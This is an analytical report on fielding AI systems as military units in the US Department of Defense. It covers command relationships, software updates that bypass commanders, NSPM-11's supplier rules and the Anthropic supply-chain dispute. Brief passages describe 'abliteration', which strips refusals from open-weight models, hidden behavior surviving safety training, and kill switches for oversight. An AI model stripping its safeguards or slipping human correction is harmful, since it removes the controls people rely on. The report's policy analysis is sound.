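# Commanding AI Systems as Military Units: Tactical, Operational and Strategic Management in the US Department of Defense

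## What it means to field AI as a unit

An AI unit is one or more AI systems that a military assigns a mission under a named human commander, much as it would a company of soldiers. The systems may run drones or vehicles, or they may consist of software alone. National leaders decide the laws and funding that govern the unit, staffs prepare it and check that it works, and someone in the field gives it orders and watches what it does. In the United States, this work falls to the Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

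At the end of 2026 the department had no settled structure for AI units, but it was building one. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would combine the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders want it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The Army's plans go further. Its acting secretary ordered "autonomous force structure" across aviation, armor, artillery, supply, engineer and training formations, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Force structure means the units themselves, so the Army is planning to form units as well as buy systems.

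### Command, control and the levels of war

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI and can be explained with a simple example of human soldiers. Suppose a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, has to stop an enemy from crossing a river.

Command is the legal authority to direct forces, with responsibility for what they do. For example, a brigade commander orders a company to hold a bridge and is accountable for the result. Control is the monitoring and correcting by which a commander keeps forces to the plan. In the same example, the commander's staff follows the company's radio reports and shifts artillery fire when the enemy moves. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Army researchers, similarly distinguishes deciding and ordering from monitoring and influencing. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes one officer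 who commands and ten to fifteen staff who provide the control.

*Technology and Command* (McClure, 2000) quotes an older US definition of command, from the 1994 joint military dictionary, that also includes responsibility for the "health, welfare, morale, and discipline" of assigned personnel. It is hard to say what any of those words would mean for a drone.

The tactical level of war covers single engagements, such as the company's fight for the bridge. The operational level covers campaigns that link engagements, such as a plan to hold three rivers in turn while reserves arrive. The strategic level covers national policy, law and resources, such as the decision to send the brigade abroad and pay for it. McClure observed that events move more slowly at higher levels. Tactical events might be timed by the minutes a platoon needs to cross a field, operational events by the orbit of a satellite,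 and strategic events by the seasons.

Mission command is the US doctrine of telling subordinates the purpose and limits of a mission and letting them choose how to carry it out. For example, a brigade commander tells a captain to keep a bridge closed until dark and lets him place his own guns. Commander's intent is the short statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan fails. If the captain knows that the enemy must stay on the far bank until the division has withdrawn, he will also block a ford that his orders didn't mention.

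McDowell and colleagues trace this way of commanding to the nineteenth century, when armies outgrew their communications. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke selected and trained officers so much alike that each could predict what the others would do without a message, so a short statement of intent was enough. Machines lack this shared training, and a large part of the problem of commanding them is whether anything else can replace it. The Army has been studying the problem for some years. Lafontaine (2019), in *Army Futures Leveraging Mission Command for Effective Soldier, Robot Teams*, described work at Army Futures Command on mission command for mixed teams of soldiers and robots.

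### Tools, weapons and units

A model is a trained network whose learned numbers, or weights, produce an AI system's outputs. An agent is a model joined to tools, memory and a planning loop so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. It takes a goal, picks a first step, performs it with a tool, checks the result and picks the next step. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), an Air Force cyber officer, writes that agents under a human commander with a mission and an intent form a warfighting unit.

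The phrase "military AI" covers all of this and much more. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that writers should drop it and name the system they mean, because a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. For command, it helps to distinguish three kinds of system.

A decision-support tool advises a person. Wood and colleagues describe one such tool, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges data from satellites, radars and social media, identifies objects such as vehicles, and alerts an analyst when the data match a rule the analyst has set. The analyst or a superior then decides what to do. The usual worry about such tools is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

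A weapon with autonomous functions carries out some steps of an attack by itself. The Navy has had one since 1979, the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles. It searches for a target, assesses it, tracks it, fires and checks whether it hit. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, reserves the name "autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition but finds none that everyone accepts. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the same disagreement around Pentagon policy and favors updating the department's definitions without replacing them.

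An AI unit receives a mission and may use the same hardware as a tool or a weapon, but the military organizes it differently. A camera drone that a soldier steers is equipment, but it becomes part of a unit when the military puts it and a dozen others under a planning agent, assigns the group a stretch of river to watch until morning, and names an officer who is accountable for it. A unit may be unarmed, in which case Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. Nichols points out that the directive also excludes autonomous cyber systems.

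People also classify these systems by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it.

These labels describe how a system is designed to be supervised, but supervision can differ in practice. A Phalanx operator can override the gun, which puts a human on the loop, but McClure thought the gun reacts so quickly that stepping in would be irrelevant or make matters worse. Human approval can also become a formality. In *Could Autonomous Systems Hold Rank?*, a 2019 British essay published by Wavell Room, Major Andy Bell wondered how much scrutiny a soldier in a fast-moving fight would give to a target that a computer had already picked.

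### Subordinate or tool?

Nichols wants the department to command agents as subordinates rather than "use" them. His case depends on several claims about what agents can do, some stronger than others.

Nichols argues that AI agents can receive intent. He cites some published proposals but relies mostly on his own hobby. Since 2023 he has run what he calls a task force in his basement, now dozens of agents on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers, whose mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers hoard it. He says he learned to convey intent to them through trial and error. Only Nichols checks the results, he risks only his own money, and he concedes that his basement work does not translate to combat. His experience makes the claim plausible for one purchasing task, but whether it holds in combat remains an open question. Hepworth and colleagues are more guarded.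 They asked whether machines could meet each principle of mission command in Western doctrine, including trust, shared understanding, initiative and acceptance of risk. For several principles they answered "Yes and No", depending on the role of the machine and of the people around it.

Nichols also holds that agents can act when they lose contact with their commander, a test he takes from a 2012 paper on mission command by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He adds that the unit must control the model's weights and run them on hardware it can reach, since an agent that depends on a vendor's data center stops working when it loses that connection. This condition seems right, but the test is too easy. A cruise missile also keeps going after it loses contact with its launcher, and nobody thinks of it as a subordinate. An agent would differ from a missile if it could do what the captain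 did at the ford, and change the plan to serve the order's purpose when the details no longer fit. Nichols reports that his agents work within his intent while he is unreachable, but he describes no case in which one changed a plan this way.

His next claim is that commanders can record what an agent is fit to do, as they do for soldiers. He would start from the raw task results of METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The results are uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a human expert 30 hours, but it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A record is therefore possible, but it has to cover each task separately, because success on a hard task does not guarantee success on an easy one. The record would not settle the dispute, since armies also keep test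 records on trucks.

Nichols bases his last argument on the wording of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum, which President Trump signed in June, orders an update of Directive 3000.09 so that the AI systems the department adopts "respect the chain of command". Nichols reasons that respect requires the choice to follow a rule or break it. He says that agents have this choice and that he knows of no tool that does. The argument relies heavily on one verb, which the drafters may have meant in the ordinary sense of "comply with".

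The same memorandum also contains an objection to his view. In it, the White House defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass. On the natural reading, an individual is a person, so an agent cannot be a link in the chain. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the definition covers only the people through whom authority passes and leaves open what the last of them may direct, which could well be a group of agents. But Nichols expects those agents to create further agents and give them tasks that no human wrote, and orders would then pass through links that are not individuals. The safest way to reconcile this with the memorandum is probably to treat every such task as an act of the human at the bottom of the chain.

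A harder objection is that an agent can't be held answerable for failure. A commander can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails. She can pull an agent from a mission, but it has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. McClure raised the point in 2000 and called the problem intractable. Nichols accepts it in full. He argues that the commander takes on the half of the burden that a human subordinate would have carried, and he regards this as the reason to have a commander. His rule for who answers for a failure is coherent, but in adopting it he concedes that agents lack the answerability every other military subordinate has.

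A related objection from doctrine is that machines lack qualities mission command relies on when a commander must trust someone out of sight. Robert Bunker, a security scholar at the Army War College, argued in a 2020 paper published by the Association of the US Army (AUSA) that machines have no morals or emotions and do not understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice. Hepworth and colleagues suggest talking about command in a way that does not require an agent to have these qualities. They propose replacing the more familiar term "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", because they think "control" presumes a machine with little autonomy and a human who manages every step.

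### Dogs, a ship and a corporal

Three cases fit neither view well. In the first, Nichols reports that the Army calls its mine-detector dogs a specialized detection tool, yet assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. Dogs can disobey, so they ought to count as subordinates under Nichols's test, which is based on choice. The Army has not needed to call them that because it assigns the mission to a team that includes a handler, who can answer for what happens. This suggests that the Army can assign missions and track readiness without deciding whether whatever does the detecting is a tool or a subordinate.

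According to Nichols, Sea Hunter, an uncrewed surface vessel that tracks submarines, operates under sparse remote supervision and recently moved from prototype status to fleet control. The word "tool" fits it poorly because it runs for long stretches without anyone directly controlling it. But after a collision, the Navy would need to know which officer had authority over the vessel at the time, and calling the vessel a subordinate would not identify that officer.

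The third case is imaginary. Nichols mentions a British officer who suggested promoting a robot to corporal, and he probably means Bell's essay. Bell pictured an infantry fighting vehicle in 2050 that holds a corporal's rank and leads eight soldiers, giving each of them orders through a headset. Regiments already give rank to animal mascots, so he did not see rank itself as the obstacle. He wondered whether soldiers would trust a machine leader that might not share their danger, and whether anyone could hold a machine accountable. He added that if the machine can think, switching it off or reprogramming it as punishment also raises ethical questions. The White House definition rules out an American version, because authority over soldiers would pass through a machine. Nichols wants pilot units to start with intelligence and cyber work and to stop short of lethal force, "and especially" short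 of a robot corporal.

The two camps disagree more about words than about practice. Neither would put a machine above people, and both hold a human responsible. Thinking of an AI unit as a "subordinate" helps when writing its orders, recording what it can do and planning for lost contact. For deciding who answers for a failure, "tool" is the sounder term, because the inquiry then goes straight to a person.

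### The machine commander of 2000

The robot corporal belongs to an older line of thought in which the machine gives the orders. In July 2000 McClure, then an Air Force lieutenant colonel at the Air War College, proposed that the military examine a "machine commander", a system that would make and execute command decisions rather than only advise on them. He cites a forum on command technology that had called in 1987 for a debate on a "software commander".

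He argued that battles were speeding up, that the human mind can absorb only so much, and that a commander who decides more slowly than events unfold can no longer control what happens through her orders. He also expected smaller forces to make mission command too wasteful, because units that act on their own initiative use up scarce weapons faster. He thought commanders would go back to directing everything from the center, find that they could not keep up, and turn to machines. He proposed internal limits on the machine's behavior and a human supervisor with a kill switch, but admitted that the switch would work only if the supervisor noticed the trouble in time.

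Nichols lists McClure's proposal among the writings on whether agents can receive intent, but McClure's machine would replace a slow human commander at the top of the chain, while the agents Nichols has in mind would work at the bottom, under a human who may be out of reach. McClure also expected mission command to give way under pressure, whereas Nichols wants to extend it to machines. McClure's two hardest objections were responsibility, discussed earlier, and legal authority. He found that nobody had thought seriously about the law governing a command function in nonhuman hands. Both objections are weaker for a unit at the bottom of the chain, but they still apply.

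### An invented unit

The management problems are easier to see in a hypothetical unit of 24 drones, one planning agent and four human supervisors, which the Army has attached to a brigade. The brigade gives the unit a mission, such as watching the river in the earlier example and reporting any attempt to cross. The planning agent divides the mission into tasks, assigns drones to them, and reassigns drones when some run low on power or fail to return. The supervisors watch the feeds and can halt a drone or the whole unit. The drones carry cameras, and the brigade might later ask to arm some of them.

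The invented unit is ambitious compared with what soldiers have tried. DVIDS, a military news service, reported that in a July 2024 exercise, a cavalry platoon ran four robots from two control vehicles and concluded that it needed a third control vehicle.

At the tactical level, the main problem with the hypothetical unit is trust. A supervisor sees the planning agent pull six drones away from the bridge at night and has perhaps a minute to decide whether the agent has found the ford or made a mistake. The brigade gains little from the agent if she always overrules it, but her supervision is a formality if she never does.

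At the operational level, the majors and senior sergeants on the brigade staff need to know which tasks an AI unit has passed, under what conditions, and whether the latest software update changed any of those results before they can include it in a plan. Few of them have trained for this kind of planning.

At the strategic level, the problem is policy and law. Someone has to place the invented unit under a commander and decide who else may alter it, including whether the company that built its model can. If the brigade wants armed drones, someone also has to get approval under rules that the White House has ordered the department to revise. These decisions are made on the slowest of McClure's timescales, while the software they govern may change from month to month.

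## Deciding who commands an AI unit and who else can change it

One headquarters often sends a US military unit into battle while another trains its people, and a neighboring battalion may borrow the unit for a night. Joint doctrine, the rules that all the services share, sorts these powers into five relationships. The definitions were written for people, ships and vehicles, so applying them to an AI unit takes some interpretation, especially when someone wants to retrain a model.

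### The five command relationships

Combatant command is the broadest form of command authority. Federal law gives it to the officers who lead the combatant commands, and they cannot delegate it. These commands are large headquarters, such as European Command, that run US operations in a region or a specialty. A combatant commander could give the hypothetical unit of 24 drones a mission, move it across her region, regroup it with other forces or take it away from the brigade. Her authority extends to joint training and logistics, so she could probably also tell the unit to skip an update or ask for a model adapted to the local terrain, though her staff would rarely include the engineers to build one.

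Operational control is the authority to organize and employ a force. It isn't limited to the operational level of war, so a brigade commander can hold it. Suppose the order attaching the invented unit gives him this authority. He can assign the unit missions, move it, take it off a task, and lend eight drones to one battalion while pairing the rest with an artillery battery. He can also change mission settings, such as the patrol boundary. But operational control does not by itself cover logistics, a unit's internal organization or its training. Retraining a model looks most like training, so he can change what he asks the planning agent to do but can't alter the agent itself.

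Tactical control is the narrower authority to direct a force's movements and tasks for a given mission. If the brigade commander grants it to an infantry battalion until sunrise, the battalion can send the drones to the ford and call them back, but it can't regroup them or reconfigure the agent.

Administrative control runs through the services and covers organization, equipment, supply, training, readiness and discipline. The Army officer who holds it can't send a drone to the river, but he can replace the cameras, change the number of supervisors, and arrange with the combatant commander to bring the unit home for repair. On the most natural reading, he can also have the model retrained. For human soldiers, administrative control mostly means keeping a unit fit to fight, but for an AI unit it also includes the power to change how the unit makes decisions.

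In a support relationship, a common superior tells one commander to help another without handing over the force. If the drones stayed with an aviation brigade and supported the infantry, the infantry commander would say which stretch of river to watch and for how long. The aviation commander would choose which drones to use and how. The infantry commander could not reconfigure the unit, retrain its model or withdraw it, and would have to take complaints to their common superior.

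### How an update bypasses the chain of command

These relationships work because changing how a human unit behaves takes an order, training or new equipment, all of which its commander notices. A software update can change an AI unit's behavior overnight without any of these signs.

Suppose another unit loses drones in the desert because their batteries run out. Engineers then train the planning agent to bring drones back earlier, and they send the new version to every unit that uses the agent. The invented unit on the river now leaves the ford uncovered for an hour before dawn because its drones return earlier, although its mission has not changed and nobody gave it an order. The engineers who caused the gap have no command over the unit and may not know that it operates on the river.

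Offices with this kind of reach already exist. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems in the summer of 2026. A portfolio manager oversees the programs that buy and maintain equipment but does not command troops.

Technical offices have long held some power over units outside their command. For example, engineers can ground a type of helicopter over a cracked part. When that happens, the commander knows at once what he can no longer use. But if an update changes how his drones carry out an order, he may not notice, because they still fly.

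NSPM-11, the White House's June memorandum, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action, and "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward a set of objectives. Adopted systems must have both properties, but the definitions don't specify who should use them. In the invented unit, the four supervisors can correct the agent because they can watch the feeds and halt a drone, but whoever trains the model can steer it. A commander with only the supervisors' powers learns about a change to the model after the unit has acted on it.

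The best remedy is probably to separate building a new version from installing it. Engineers could train new versions as often as they like, but no version would reach the drones until an Army official had released it and the brigade commander had chosen when to install it. Nichols, the Air Force officer who wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates, similarly proposes that certifying officials from the services validate an adjusted model before a unit receives it, and that a technical officer inside the unit check it again if the commander retrains it.

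A brigade commander's veto can cause trouble of its own. If an enemy can exploit a flaw to take over the drones, the danger extends to neighboring units, and a commander in the middle of an operation may still want to postpone the fix. The certifying official should therefore be able to withdraw a dangerous version and ground the unit, but not to install a different version without telling the brigade. One workable division of powers over the invented unit would be:

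| Power over the invented unit | Who would hold it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the unit to the brigade or take it away | Combatant commander | Cannot delegate combatant command itself |
| Give it missions and pair it with other forces | Brigade commander | Needs operational control |
| Direct its drones for one task | Battalion commander who borrows it | Authority ends with the task |
| Change mission settings, such as patrol boundaries | Senior supervisor | Only within the range that testers have covered |
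| Halt a drone or the whole unit | Any of the four supervisors | None; no approval needed |
| Retrain or replace the model | Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | May not install it in the unit |
| Release a version or withdraw a dangerous one | Army certifying official | Must notify the brigade |
| Choose when a released version goes in | Brigade commander | May postpone it but may not alter it |

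The role this table gives the portfolio manager would need a written agreement, because the portfolio manager's office serves the whole department and the Army has administrative control of the unit. The company that built the model is not listed in the table. It could offer new versions to the portfolio manager, but it would have no power over the unit in the field.

### Existing formations, components or a central command

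If the department fields many AI units, it also has to decide where to assign them between missions. The Army's plan to add autonomous force structure to its aviation, armor, artillery and other formations would keep AI units with the troops they support. Soldiers would train with the machines they later fight beside, and brigade commanders would know how their own AI units behave. But dozens of brigades may want different changes to the same model, and a small formation can't afford its own engineers.

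A service component, the part of a service that works for a combatant command, could fill some of that gap. US Army Pacific, for example, is the Army's component for Indo-Pacific Command. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth expects each service to set up a component command for autonomous warfare. An Army component could employ the certifying official and the engineers, keep a pool of AI units, and lend them to brigades.

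Hegseth's larger project is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to have "service-like authorities", Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Usually, the services train and equip forces and the combatant commands use them. Special Operations Command is the best-known exception, because it has its own budget and buys some of its own equipment. Hegseth probably wants a similar arrangement. He spoke of joining procurement to operations so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs could learn from each other quickly.

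Project Agincourt, the team building the command, set out the steps toward its October 2027 target in a memo of 30 November. According to Vincent, it planned to issue guidance to the force and direct the services on robotics career fields by 4 December, discuss the new authorities with Congress by 31 December, and send President Trump a nominee for first commander by 7 January 2027.

Vincent also reports that a new unified combatant command requires authorization by statute. Existing law lets a president establish combatant commands, so the service-like authorities probably need an act of Congress most. Under the memo, if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth can only delegate powers he already has. A headquarters built this way could set standards and coordinate purchases, but it might lack the independent budget that makes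 Special Operations Command unusual.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had its own plan some months earlier. Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, reported in June that the committee's version of the annual defense authorization bill would create such a command, called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, under a four-star general. The committee advanced the bill by 18 votes to nine, according to Nichols, who also notes that the proposed command excludes autonomous cyber systems. An AI unit made up only of cyber operations software would have to be assigned elsewhere.

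Congress had not settled the final act for fiscal 2027 by late November 2026. Negotiators were still working on a joint text when the chair of the House Armed Services Committee spoke to reporters, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". The Agincourt memo's fallback suggests that the Pentagon was not counting on getting its statute. Meanwhile, Senate appropriators separately proposed an extra $3 billion for the existing Defense Autonomous Working Group to develop and buy drones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

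Hegseth's case for centralizing depends on the speed of adaptation. He concluded from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins a war and that a force needs a system designed for adapting. The history of US Army tanks offers some support for centralizing. Congress put them under the infantry in 1920, and for years the infantry wanted them mainly to accompany soldiers on foot. Existing branches could similarly limit AI units to supporting their own forces. A central command could also reduce the update problem, because one four-star officer would be responsible for both the engineers who change a model and its performance in the field.

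One argument against a central command is that the brigade on the river would still be the one using the unit in combat, and to that brigade the command would be one more distant office that can change the model. A single headquarters also fits awkwardly with Hegseth's plan to push decisions and money toward frontline units. Centralizing could make one mistake more damaging, too. Nichols warns that agents can fail together because many of them may carry the same weights, so a central command that standardized on one model would give every unit the same flaws. The command could fix those flaws everywhere at once, which partly answers the objection, but the fix would come too late for the first brigade to encounter them.

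On balance, centralizing makes the most sense for building and testing models and the least sense for assigning missions. The mission the Pentagon has approved for the Autonomous Warfare Command mostly fits this. It focuses on working with industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in quantity, so the command may mainly supply units to other commanders. Those commanders would still need the right to decide when a new version is installed.

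### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

All of this assumes that the government controls the model, but private companies make most of the strongest models. In NSPM-11, the White House tells the national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. The agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade the system, or materially modify it without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

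Taken literally, the demand limits what a company is able to do. A company that runs a model on its own servers is able to switch it off even if it has promised never to, so the demand favors models on hardware that the government controls. But the demand requires only the federal government's approval, not the commander's. A program office in Washington could approve a modification that the brigade never hears about, and the supplier would have complied in full.

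To enforce this demand, agency heads must order the termination of contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. Termination may be "for default", which treats the company as having failed to perform, or "for convenience", which lets the government leave a contract it no longer wants. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational necessity or testing, and the agency head must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

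Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The timing of the White House memorandum makes that reading plausible, but the text is less clear. A usage limit in a contract takes away permission, but it is arguable whether it is also a "capability to prevent use", particularly if the company has no technical way to enforce it.

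In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials assess the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, describes a government that depends on technology it did not design and can't replicate. He thinks it is right to forbid supplier "kill switches" and to hire several rival companies so that none becomes a choke point. But he finds that the memorandum leaves open who decides what a system may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to decide. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, welcomes the emphasis on human accountability but asks how the country benefits if it loses the talent and technology of one of the leading AI companies.

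Congress was considering "right to repair" provisions, included in both the House and Senate bills, that would give the services more freedom to fix the ordinary equipment they own. Defense Daily reports that the House chair doubted major reforms would survive. If such a right covered software, a brigade would depend less on a drone's maker to keep the drone working.

### The dispute with Anthropic

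Horowitz was referring to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

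In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

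Anthropic's argument was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also denied having the kind of control over the model that would worry a commander. The district court found it undisputed that the company has no access to its model once the government deploys it, can't see directly how the department uses it, and can enforce its limits only through the contract. Claude Gov records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitoring can't intervene.

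The Pentagon argues that a commander can't stop to negotiate terms on the battlefield. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lawfare describes a further concern that Anthropic might have built undisclosed limits into the model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

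Two courts reached different results on much the same facts. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process, and that the designation did not fit the statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The court also noted that the government had kept negotiating with Anthropic while portraying it as a saboteur, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. However, the court accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

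On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, while FASCSA covers the same sort of risk from "any person", which the majority took to include a supplier with no hostile intent. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought FASCSA required malicious intent too.

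The majority's evidence was mixed. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. The court also relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The district court found that staff there were using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Steptoe adds that the majority cited evidence that Anthropic had called a potential military operation a breach of its terms. That evidence is more damaging to the company and is in tension with Amodei's public statement that it had never objected to particular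 operations.

The September ruling may not be the last decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials backed the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and supplied the reasons later, and that the ruling would discourage companies from building safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon may exclude Claude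 from its contracts, while the California court's injunction still blocks the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

In April, when the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation during the litigation, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that "operational control" belongs to the military and "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reports. Anthropic never had operational control in the doctrinal sense, since it couldn't give a unit a mission or move it. It did have the engineers' kind of power, because it trained the model and so shaped how the model responds to orders. The majority in the September ruling was right to take this seriously, but every supplier of a trained model has the same power, including those that accept "all lawful uses". At oral argument Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according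 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, which is equally true of the technology Anthropic's rivals supply. The Pentagon can reasonably reply that it has less trust in a supplier that has said it wants limits. Even if it switches suppliers, though, the brigade will still have a model whose behavior someone else has shaped, and only testing can show whether that model will refuse an order.

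### Remote models and models the unit holds

A remote model runs in a data center, so it depends on a connection that an enemy can cut or corrupt. Nichols doesn't think moving the model from the supplier's servers to a military data center is enough, because a unit in the field may not be able to reach that either, and the building is an obvious target. The administration's budget requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, MeriTalk reports. That money could free the department from suppliers' servers, but it would do little to help a brigade reach a remote model while its radios are jammed.

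Political decisions can also cut a unit off from its AI model. Nichols cites the order to drop Anthropic as evidence that a unit can lose a model to a contract dispute or policy change before an enemy acts. NSPM-11 only partly protects against this because its supplier clause restricts companies and adversaries, and in the Anthropic case the government ordered the removal. A brigade that had built its plans around Claude would still have had to replace it.

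Remote models can be much larger than anything that fits on a field computer, and Nichols concedes that more computing power improves performance. A central team can also fix a flaw once for everyone, and an enemy that captures the drones doesn't get the model. For slow work far from the enemy, such as comparing several plans for a campaign, these advantages probably outweigh the risk of losing the connection.

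For units near the enemy, Nichols prefers small models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Losing a downloaded foreign model gives an adversary almost nothing new, whereas a captured closed model could reveal both the technology and the tactics trained into it. But he admits that the leading open models are Chinese and that a model can carry hidden behavior that survives safety training. He would use foreign weights only where the army can survive a failure, and he wants the Pentagon to invest in American alternatives.

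Holding the weights also lets a unit remove a model's refusals. Nichols does this to his own models by "abliteration", a technique that suppresses the internal patterns associated with refusing a request. The technique is relevant to the Pentagon's fear that a model will refuse a request during an operation. He warns that it is "not surgical" and may damage other behavior, so he tests each model again before using it. A brigade that did this itself would take over the job of changing the model from an office with far more engineering skill.

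There are other options besides local and remote. The district court described Claude Gov as a closed model whose commercial supplier had no access to it after deployment. A similar arrangement would suit the invented unit if the supplier's model is small enough to run on the brigade's computers. The portfolio manager would obtain each new version from the supplier and keep a copy, the Army official would release it, and the brigade would install it between missions. The brigade would also keep the previous version so that the supervisors could return to it if the new one began leaving the ford uncovered.

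## Getting an AI unit approved under policy and law

Before a brigade can use an AI unit, officials outside the brigade must decide whether the unit is a weapon and, if so, how much of an attack it carries out by itself. Most of the later steps depend on that decision. An unarmed unit mainly needs a safety review and permission to connect to military networks. If the unit will choose its own targets, three senior Pentagon officials usually have to approve it before engineers develop it, and three have to approve it again before troops receive it.

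The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered another update, due by 3 September. No new version was public by 4 December, so the 2023 text remained the only public guide to the process.

### Classifying the unit

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) divides weapons with autonomous functions into two classes, depending on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can select its own targets, and it still belongs to this class if a human "on the loop" can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the munition.

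Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on how precisely the operator describes the target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. If an operator marks four tanks on her screen and armed drones attack those four, the drones are acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If she instead tells them to attack any tank of a given model that reaches the riverbank, the weapon is autonomous because the software picks the individual targets.

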